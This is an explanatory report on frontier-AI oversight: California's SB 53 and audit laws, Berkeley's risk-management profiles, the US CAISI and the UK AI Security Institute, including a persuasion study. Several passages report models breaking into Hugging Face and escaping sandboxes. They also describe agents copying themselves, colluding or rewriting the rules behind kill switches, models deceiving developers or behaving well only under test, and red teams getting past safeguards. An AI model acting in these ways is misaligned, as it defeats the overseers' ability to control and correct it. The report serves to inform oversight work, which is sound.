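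GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) gives the final text of the law, which applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that a single incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, much less than the EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover.

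| What the group proposed | What SB 53 requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how the company manages risk | A public framework, reviewed every year, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Adopted |
| Publish how it protects model weights | A description in the framework, with redactions for security | Adopted |
| Publish details of pre-release tests, including outsiders' time, access, pay and freedom to speak | Summaries of risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" | Weakened |
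| Publish how it acquires data and how people use its models | Nothing on either (another California law covers some training data) | Left out |
| Assessment by independent third parties | A description of how the company approaches using third parties | Weakened |
| A safe harbour for researchers | Nothing | Left out |
| A system for passing on flaws that researchers find | Nothing | Left out |
| Whistleblower protection, possibly for contractors and for more than illegal acts | Protection for employees who handle critical safety risks, if they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act | Adopted in part |
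| Compulsory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users, with a narrow definition at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; the public may also report | Adopted |
| Thresholds that suit the law's purpose, with compute at most as a first filter | A compute threshold, then a revenue threshold for the heavier duties | Adopted in part |
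| A way to update the thresholds | Yearly recommendations to the legislature | Weakened |

The biggest omissions from the law are two proposals about outside testers and auditors. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required companies to publish how much access and time outside testers had, whether they were independent, and what limits the company had placed on them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted to add yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists compulsory audits among the proposals that legislators dropped.

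The group's sixth principle lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as key instruments of transparency. In the law's opening findings, the legislature copied this sentence almost word for word but removed third-party evaluations.

On outside testing, the law only requires a company to describe what it does. A company could probably comply by stating that it uses no outside testers. But if its framework promises external testing, it has to keep that promise or risk a penalty. This gives the law some force but may also tempt companies to promise less.

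The July bill would also have stopped a company from using a contract to silence an outside organisation that had helped it assess catastrophic risks and wanted to alert the attorney general. The final law, SB 53, protects only certain employees. It would not protect a university laboratory that was working under a confidentiality agreement and told the state about something alarming it had found. The law does more for employees on the group's other question about whistleblowing. A large developer breaks the law by ignoring its own framework, so safety staff can report that without having to show that anyone was in danger.

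The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fell into another category, such as models deceiving their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The group had recommended starting with a narrow definition and widening it later, and the break-in looks like a good reason to widen it.

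The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The revenue threshold is the kind of company-level measure the group had warned about, although they accepted that exempting small businesses makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups. Under this threshold, a start-up with billions from investors but few customers could train one of the world's most powerful models without having to publish a safety framework.

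### A yearly role for academics

SB 53 gives academics one regular role, which is to give input on reviews of the law's definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must take into account input from "stakeholders, including academics", along with industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

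The department must also consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Bommasani and colleagues proposed these three practical tests for any threshold, and the tests are probably the clearest case of the group's technical advice being written into the statute.

The role is otherwise modest. The department doesn't have to appoint a panel, pay anyone or explain why it rejected a professor's advice, and the review covers only who falls under the law. Academics have no similar role in judging whether a company's framework is good. The July bill would have let the attorney general change the main definition by regulation after considering the same kind of input. Under the law, the department instead sends a report to the legislature, which doesn't have to act on it.

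Four seats on the consortium planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, go to universities and other research institutions.

### Auditors in 2026

The legislature returned to outside assessment a year later. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that wanted audits in SB 53. McNerney said his law implemented one of the main recommendations of the governor's experts, according to La Nación's *Oficial y confirmado*.

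AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits an AI company's internal controls, processes or systems for compliance with California law. From 2029, auditors must register with the state's Government Operations Agency before offering or carrying out this work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They may not have an interest that would impair their objectivity, audit their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject matter at the company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must cover what they examined, what they found, how the company should fix any problems, and whether it followed its own safety standards.

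SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the "independent verification organisation". To qualify, an auditor must show the agency that it can assess AI risks and knows which measurements and methods to use. It must then report annually on its methods and on any funding that might affect its independence.

No company has to hire either kind of auditor. Bauer-Kahan told CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", but these laws still allow it to. The main incentive to hire an auditor is legal. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, the company's having had an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and Mondaq suggests that courts may treat it as a mitigating factor. A company that expects lawsuits might pay for an audit for that reason, though it might also worry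 about creating a document that lists its failings.

The laws also depart from the group's idea of a third party. A company will normally choose and pay its auditor, which makes the auditor a contractor in the group's terms. Registration and independence rules should help, but the auditor will still have an interest in being hired again.

Mondaq describes no rule that would prevent a university from registering. Suppose a company asked a Berkeley laboratory to check whether the company had followed its SB 53 framework before releasing a model. The laboratory would need written procedures that refer to recognised auditing standards, and it would have to keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. A professor who had helped write the framework could not audit it. If the company also paid for doctoral students in the same department, the university would have to decide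 whether an outsider would reasonably doubt its objectivity. The higher tier might suit a university better because it rewards expertise in measuring risk, but the university's funding would then face scrutiny every year.

From 2029, it will be illegal to conduct an audit of compliance with state law without registering, and this could affect ordinary research. A study of how easily a model gives dangerous answers is probably not such an audit, but a paper that examined whether a company had kept to its published framework would be closer to one. The agency would help researchers by making clear that academic work of this kind doesn't count.

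Illinois's SB 315 makes audits mandatory, which guarantees auditors a market and keeps companies that would rather not know the results from opting out. California's approach lets the state decide who is competent before anyone has to hire them, which matters because qualified evaluators are scarce. The two approaches may end up working together, because SB 813 requires California's agency to accept audits already done under substantially similar requirements. A developer that has to pay for an audit in Illinois might therefore be able to use much of it in California.

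California may still move towards compulsory measures. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Newsom ordered the agency to speed up its work. The agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives both that date and 1 December 2027 for the opening of the auditor registry. The order also called for national experts to help the agency recommend stronger measures to the governor by 16 November 2026. They were to consider independent verification of companies' frameworks and risk assessments, a government-verified "kill switch", incident reports that cover loss of control, and verification organisations working inside the companies.

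## Berkeley's risk-management guidance and the US federal testing centre

Anyone who writes or audits a safety framework under SB 53 needs some idea of what good risk management involves. They can consult a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Researchers at UC Berkeley have turned that framework into detailed guidance for general-purpose models. NIST also houses CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models. No company has to follow the guidance or submit to the tests.

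### NIST's four functions

NIST published the framework in 2023 for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems of any kind. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks and which policies they follow.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for, how people might use or misuse it, and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** test the system and keep track of the risks, including those that are hard to measure.
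- **Manage:** decide whether to go ahead, and whether to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each risk.

The Govern function applies to all of an organisation's work on AI risk, while the organisation can apply the Map, Measure and Manage functions to one system at one stage of its life. The four functions contain 19 categories, each with numbered subcategories. Under Map 1.5, for example, an organisation decides and records how much risk it will tolerate.

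The framework clearly states that an organisation should safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until it can manage them. But each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk, and the advice is generic. The developer of a model with thousands of possible uses needs more help to recognise a catastrophic risk.

### How Berkeley adapted the framework

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity tried to supply that help with a "profile", which adapts the framework to one kind of technology. The first version came out in November 2023 and the second, version 1.1, in January 2025. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), as the second version is titled, lists eight authors. Six give the centre as their affiliation, and the other two are Brandie Nonnecke of the CITRIS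 Policy Lab and Dan Hendrycks of the Berkeley AI Research Lab.

The group collected comments on drafts from model developers, other companies, civil society, academics and government, and drew on existing practices at DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face. This makes it harder for a provider to argue that the advice is impractical, but the common practices of a young industry may not be good ones. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that best practice is still at an early stage and that they ultimately relied on their own judgement.

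The profile sets nine high-priority steps as the minimum for anyone using it. These include setting limits on unacceptable risk, using red teams to look for dangerous capabilities, and revisiting all the steps before each major decision to proceed. Developers should no more than triple training compute before testing again, because new abilities are easier to deal with when they are only partly developed. A company that last tested a model trained with 10²⁵ operations and wants to reach 10²⁶ would have to stop and test at least twice on the way, for instance at 3 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵.

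The profile also covers models that a company builds for research or keeps for its own staff. The EU AI Act generally exempts testing before release, so the voluntary guidance is broader than the law in this respect.

### Following cyber risk through the profile

Suppose a provider worries that its next model could help people break into computer networks. Supervisors could base some obvious checks on the records the profile recommends, although it has no checklist for them.

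| Step | What the provider would document | What a supervisor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1: foreseeable uses and misuses | Ways to misuse the model, such as writing malware | Does the list include attacks that people have already carried out with AI? |
| Map 1.5: risk tolerance | The level of risk at which the company would stop, with a safety margin | Did the company set the limit before it saw the test results? |
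| Map 5.1: likelihood and size of harm | Estimates for each kind of attack, using records of past incidents | Did an unlikely but catastrophic attack get enough weight? |
| Measure 1.1 and 1.3: testing | Red-team methods and results, and any risk left unmeasured, with the reason | Which version did the testers have, for how long, and how independent were they? |
| Manage 1.1: whether to proceed | The decision and the evidence for it | Does the decision match the limit? |
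| Manage 1.3: response | The safeguards chosen, the options rejected and the reasons | Do the safeguards hold when somebody else attacks them? |
| Govern 4.2: reporting | A public account of the risks, with sensitive details kept for auditors | Does the public account match the internal records? |

Suppose the provider decides not to release any model that can complete more than 20 of 50 simulated break-ins, and to act at 15 to leave a margin. When its red team prompts the model by hand, the model completes 11. When the team then connects the model to software that lets it run code and retry after a failure, the model completes 17.

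Barrett and colleagues recommend testing a model with the tools that later users could foreseeably give it. The relevant result is therefore 17, and the provider should add safeguards or wait. A supervisor who knew the profile would ask for this second result and not rely on the first, which alone would suggest that the model was comfortably within the limit.

The red team should then test the final version again, since late changes can introduce new weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues cite Anthropic's advice that experts need over 100 hours with a model to understand its real abilities in one field. If the provider intends to publish the weights, the team should also check whether further training would remove the safeguards.

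These records would show that the company kept to its limit of 20, but not that 20 was a safe limit. Barrett and colleagues recommend basing such limits on society's view of unacceptable risk as well as the company's own, but, like the EU Code, they do not give a number.

### A second profile, for AI agents

The 2025 profile listed escape from a sandbox, or sealed test environment, among the signs that people could lose control of a system. It recommended sandboxes and limited internet access for agents with hazardous capabilities. The break-in at Hugging Face later showed that a sandbox may not be enough.

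By then Berkeley had published separate guidance for agents, the Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. Five of the eight people who wrote version 1.1 released the profile with Charlotte Yuan in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), they argue that guidance centred on a single model is inadequate for systems that make their own decisions and may pursue their own sub-goals.

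*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a critique on Stanford Law School's website, accepts that the new profile identifies real risks, including agents that undermine oversight, copy themselves or collude. But it objects that the proposed controls assume the condition they are supposed to secure. For example, an off switch is of little use if the agent can rewrite the rules that govern it.

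This is a serious objection to any control that an agent can reach. It is a weaker objection to controls the agent cannot reach, such as a data-centre operator's ability to cut the power, though an agent that has copied itself to another company's computers may have escaped those too. The experts whom California's governor asked to consider a kill switch face the same problem.

### Influence and resemblance

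The clearest documented influence is that of NIST on Berkeley. NIST published its own profile for generative AI in July 2024, and Barrett and colleagues added actions from it to version 1.1 of Berkeley's guidance.

In a submission to NIST, UC Berkeley researchers also offered their first profile as a resource for the generative-AI guidance that the agency was preparing. This is evidence that Berkeley tried to influence NIST, but it does not show that NIST used the profile. The profile and NIST's guidance would look alike even if NIST had not used the profile, because both follow the same four functions and numbered subcategories. Better evidence would be a citation, or a draft that changed after Berkeley commented on it.

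The same caution applies in Europe. Barrett and colleagues published a separate document matching their advice to the AI Act, which shows they wanted the profile to be useful to companies subject to European law. Like the profile, the EU Code calls for risk thresholds, red teaming and independent testers. But the Berkeley group finished version 1.1 before the Code was final, and the ideas in both could have come from promises companies made to the White House in 2023. Berkeley scholars had a more direct route into state policy through the California report.

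Some developers commented on the drafts, and the Berkeley group tested its guidance retrospectively on existing models. Neither shows that a company uses the profile to decide whether to release a model. A company might well do so without announcing it, and a supervisor could ask companies whether they do.

### A Stanford philosopher inside the federal institute

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to let the government test new models before release, and then created the institute within NIST to do the testing. The institute had a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations, including Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Members could contribute to research and guidelines, but the testing agreements were between the institute and the model developers.

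A few academics joined the staff. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, was a senior adviser from April 2024 to 17 January 2025. According to NIST's *Robert Reich*, his job included leading the institute's work with civil-society organisations. He started on the same day as Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who took charge of testing, and thinks he was about the fifth person to join. By summer 2024 the institute had 20 to 25 people.

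Reich was a full-time federal employee, but Stanford paid him, under an American law that lets outside bodies lend people to the government. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk he gave two months after leaving, Reich (2025) joked that one of his main qualifications was costing the government nothing. The arrangement gives a small agency a senior adviser it might not otherwise afford, without any payment from an AI company. It is also temporary. Reich did the job during his sabbatical and left partly because he wanted time for his own projects before he had to teach again.

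Reich thinks the original agreement was easy to negotiate because companies had reasons to cooperate. In his account, their own staff know that the models could be misused, and a government test lets a company claim that it is not marking its own work. The test may also help to limit the company's liability if something later goes wrong.

The same incentive worried him, because companies might present the institute's tests as a certificate of safety. The institute repeatedly said that it was not a certification agency and that it tested only for a narrow range of risks, mainly biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. A good result did not show, for example, whether a chatbot would give a teenager dangerous advice.

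Reich also harshly criticised red teaming as companies practised it, comparing it to throwing spaghetti at a wall. Each company invented its own exercise and published it as proof that it was acting responsibly. The institute wanted tests that others could repeat with the same result.

### From safety to standards

In March 2025 Reich was cautiously hopeful about the institute's future under the Trump administration. As far as he knew, no company had withdrawn and most of the staff had stayed. He thought the focus on national security would help, since any government would want to know whether a model could assist with a biological weapon.

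He was right about the testing. The administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year and made it industry's main point of contact in government, but the centre continued to evaluate models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It has better access than most university researchers ever get. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

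The centre is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, and it has started an initiative on standards for AI agents, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The standards initiative overlaps with Berkeley's profile for agents.

Events in 2026 cast doubt on CAISI's influence on government decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took details of the new testing agreements off its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

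The same article describes how the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results apparently had little influence on it.

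### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This is hard to reconcile with Reich's recollection that Congress never authorised or funded the institute and that it relied on "couch change" from the Commerce Department. He may have meant that no law had established it. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. The UK's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer.

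The House science committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would establish CAISI in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would double the centre's regular funding to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he proposed that sum but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer's sources instead blame a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million.

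Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that CAISI could use more money because people who can test models earn far more in industry. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", which is roughly what Reich did. But an agency that relies on professors lent by universities for a year has to keep replacing people who have only just learned the job.

The bill would make CAISI's existence more secure without giving it power over companies. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should have more authority and whether it should leave NIST. A separate draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would go further and have CAISI license the organisations that audit AI models. Frontier companies would have to retain a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations. Transformer gave that draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

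### Is voluntary guidance worth having?

The arrangement is cheap. Even if testing had used CAISI's entire budget for three years, including the loan, the 40 or so evaluations would have cost less than $1 million each. That figure excludes the salaries of people on loan and the time of the companies' engineers. The government tested unreleased models without waiting for Congress to pass a law. Only eight people produced Berkeley's profile, which anyone can use.

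Reich goes further and argues that binding rules depend on this kind of work. A legislature can require companies to digitally watermark AI-generated content, but legislators cannot design the watermark, and nobody can enforce the law until specialists agree on a standard. Barrett and colleagues similarly describe their profile as "soft law" that regulators can draw on when they write binding rules. They also mention a federal proposal to make sound AI risk management a condition of government contracts, which would put pressure on companies even without a general regulation.

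But voluntary standards need somebody to punish those who ignore them, and Reich doubts that AI researchers do this. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of human embryos, conferences stopped inviting him and journals would not publish his work. Reich asked his audience at FAR.AI to name an AI developer who had suffered professionally for breaking a norm without breaking the law, and had received no answer by the end of the talk.

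The Berkeley researchers did not think voluntary guidance was enough either. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published by Tech Policy Press, they called for mandatory standards and for regulators with the authority and money to enforce them. A company that finds the profile inconvenient can skip the expensive parts, such as pausing a training run for tests, and those are likely to matter most.

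Guidance alone cannot solve the problem CAISI had in 2026. The companies cooperated, and the centre had good access and able staff, but no official had to take account of its findings and the public could no longer read them. The AI Office, by contrast, has strong powers but too few specialists. It could now use Berkeley's profile, which is free, to decide which red-team records to demand from a provider.

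## The UK AI Security Institute and its work with universities

Britain has hired the kind of specialists that the AI Office is still looking for, but given them no more power over companies than CAISI has. AISI brings researchers into government and pays universities and other organisations for work it does not do itself. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Earlier that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him that the pace of AI progress surprised even them.

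### Staff, money and secrecy

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from universities, technology companies and the intelligence agencies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. In September, a Bloomberg column in Mint put the technical staff alone at more than 100 and the annual budget at about £66 million. The government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, enough for about three and a half years at that annual budget.

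Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. This is far more than the EU AI Office can offer, but many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to join. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest.

AISI has recruited from universities since the beginning. It says that by February 2024 it had hired leaders from Oxford and DeepMind and taken on 23 researchers. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that Herbie Bradley, a doctoral candidate at Cambridge, helped to set up AISI and is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco. Xander Davies, 25, who joined after studying at Harvard, leads the red team, which recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

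The staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. An academic who joins can test models that hardly anyone outside the companies has seen, but may not be able to publish the most important findings.

### Joint posts, grants and contracts

Some researchers work for AISI without leaving their university. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists both Oxford and AISI as affiliations for three of its eight authors (Kobi Hackenburg, Hannah Rose Kirk and Christopher Summerfield). AISI paid for the study and supplied engineers. AISI's April 2024 agreement with its American counterpart also provided for transfers of experts between the two governments.

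The largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for alignment research. It supports about 60 projects, with grants averaging about £450,000 and capped at £1 million. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, the researchers also get computing power and advice from AISI's scientists. One grant pays five researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen to work full time for two years on "test awareness", a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it (ELLIS Institute, 2026). A model with this ability might behave well only during tests.

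Some of the fund's money comes from companies whose models AISI tests. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the backers. The money supports outside research, not AISI's own evaluations, and paying researchers through a government fund is better than having companies contract with them directly. But the fund could make researchers' ties to companies harder to trace. When the European Commission checks an evaluator's recent contracts with providers, it may not recognise a British government grant as a tie to them.

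Applications to the Alignment Project have closed, and AISI does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. It does expect to offer other academic grants. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that AISI has also awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, totalling about £4 million, for research on what happens when hospitals, energy grids and other essential services depend on AI.

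Contracts suit work that the government wants done to a specification. The biggest example comes from AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) describes a four-year, £10.5 million contract with the National Physical Laboratory to develop ways to test and measure highly capable AI systems. The contract is worth more than the EU's whole €9 million tender. The department awarded the contract without competition, saying that nobody else had the technical ability.

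In a July 2026 reorganisation, the government moved science into a new department for business, innovation, science and trade. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurances that AISI would keep up its momentum, Computer Weekly reported.

### The persuasion study

AISI also co-writes studies with academics. It contributed to SeCodePLT, a public test of how securely AI coding agents work, with almost 6,000 samples. Hackenburg and colleagues released a more ambitious study, on persuasion, as a preprint in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey from September.

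The study's four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then chatted with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the position again. Half of these conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The team registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to change the analysis after seeing the results.

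Previous studies had mostly compared AI with ordinary online workers, but Hackenburg and colleagues looked for much better persuaders. They ran a tournament among 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the ten policy positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

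| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The 4.1-point gap comes from the second experiment alone. In the first experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points on the same kind of comparison. The gap narrowed, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance.

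The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the team held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

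In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. On average, those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more.

When the team asked participants about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

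The study's setting also limits its findings. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and people may respond differently to someone they already know and trust. The study covered only text, so canvassers could not use their voice or face. The team also prevented everyone from pasting text, which kept out AI-written answers but may have slowed the humans down. The researchers told the models to persuade, so the results show what the models can do when asked, not how often they manipulate people in ordinary use.

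The result is still useful to a supervisor. Companies that sign the EU Code must always assess the risk of harmful manipulation, and the AI Office could ask whether a company compared its model with skilled persuaders or only with online workers. It could also ask the company to test shorter, slower replies as a safeguard in political conversations. Such replies might annoy customers with harmless questions, and they would not stop a campaign that ran a freely available model on its own computers. The finding about false claims suggests that a supervisor should check accuracy directly rather than wait for users to complain.

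Outsiders can check the statistics, because the team published its code and enough data to reproduce the results. But they can read only 24 of the conversations, because AISI's policy forbids sharing the rest, which often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model. Those are good reasons to withhold the conversations, but without them other researchers can't check, for example, whether the automated fact-checker judged most of the claims correctly.

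### The International AI Safety Report

AISI also runs the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in 2026. The United Nations has a separate scientific panel.

A British minister appointed Yoshua Bengio as chair. Bengio selects the writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting, reviews the text and decides the final scope, according to *International Resource* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's notice about the contract for the second report.

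Governments comment on the report through an Expert Advisory Panel. The 30 countries invited to the Bletchley Park summit can each nominate a member, as can the EU, the OECD and the UN. The UK government's July 2025 list of members, *International AI Safety Report*, includes professors from Brazil, China and India, a lawyer from the US Commerce Department and a Sony executive nominated by Japan. The panel advises the chair, Bengio, on the content. Its published role includes no vote or veto, so Bengio appears to make the final decisions.

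The British government paid Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, £720,000 to deliver the second report between June 2025 and March 2026. Mila had to find, employ and pay the writers, designers and copyeditors. The department awarded this contract without competition too, arguing that the writers had to be directly accountable to the chair and that only his organisation could arrange this.

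This arrangement makes it difficult for a government or a company to rewrite an inconvenient passage. It also gives Bengio a lot of influence. A writer who disagrees with him about a risk is disagreeing with the person who selected them, edits their work and is closely tied to the institute that pays them. The advisory panel can offer other views, but its advice is not binding.

### Access that others can withdraw

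For its own tests, AISI depends on companies to give it access to their models. This has sometimes worked well. According to CEPA, before OpenAI released GPT-5, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

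No British law required either company to cooperate, and the public can't easily tell which companies cooperate. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

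In September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

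Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays Politico's report. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before its partners saw the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

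On this account, the request put the United States ahead of Britain but did not exclude Britain permanently. The effect could be much the same as excluding it if the American review finished just before a model's release. The request probably also explains the missing Mythos model. Anthropic said only that the model was available to "a set of U.S. organizations", and Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation.

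The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. Companies could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to Reuters' summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed in a speech in London the next day that Britain would keep its access.

Accounts differ on why the administration changed its mind. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan, while Narayan himself credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When Bloomberg asked him whether the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

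### What Britain gets for its money

A university laboratory would find it very hard to match AISI's position. AISI can put a team of specialists on an unreleased model and tell the developer about a flaw while there is still time to fix it. It can also warn the security services about an attack technique that would be dangerous to publish. Its evaluators don't depend on a company for their salaries. Unlike CAISI, it can still publish some assessments of particular models.

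Companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they train their leading models, so AISI has little basis for checking claims about training compute or data. The AI Office, by contrast, can demand this information.

The secrecy also makes AISI hard to hold to account. If AISI finds a serious flaw and the company releases the model anyway, the public may never know. The chair of Parliament's Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). People who have left AISI can more easily give blunt public warnings. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October that AI companies' security would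 not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

AISI also cannot order a company to fix a model or delay its release, whatever its tests find. After xAI's Grok produced more than three million sexualised images, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told Parliament that AISI's testing had not prevented this and asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The example is not entirely fair to AISI, which concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and manipulation. But even if its testers had predicted the problem, they could only have asked xAI to act.

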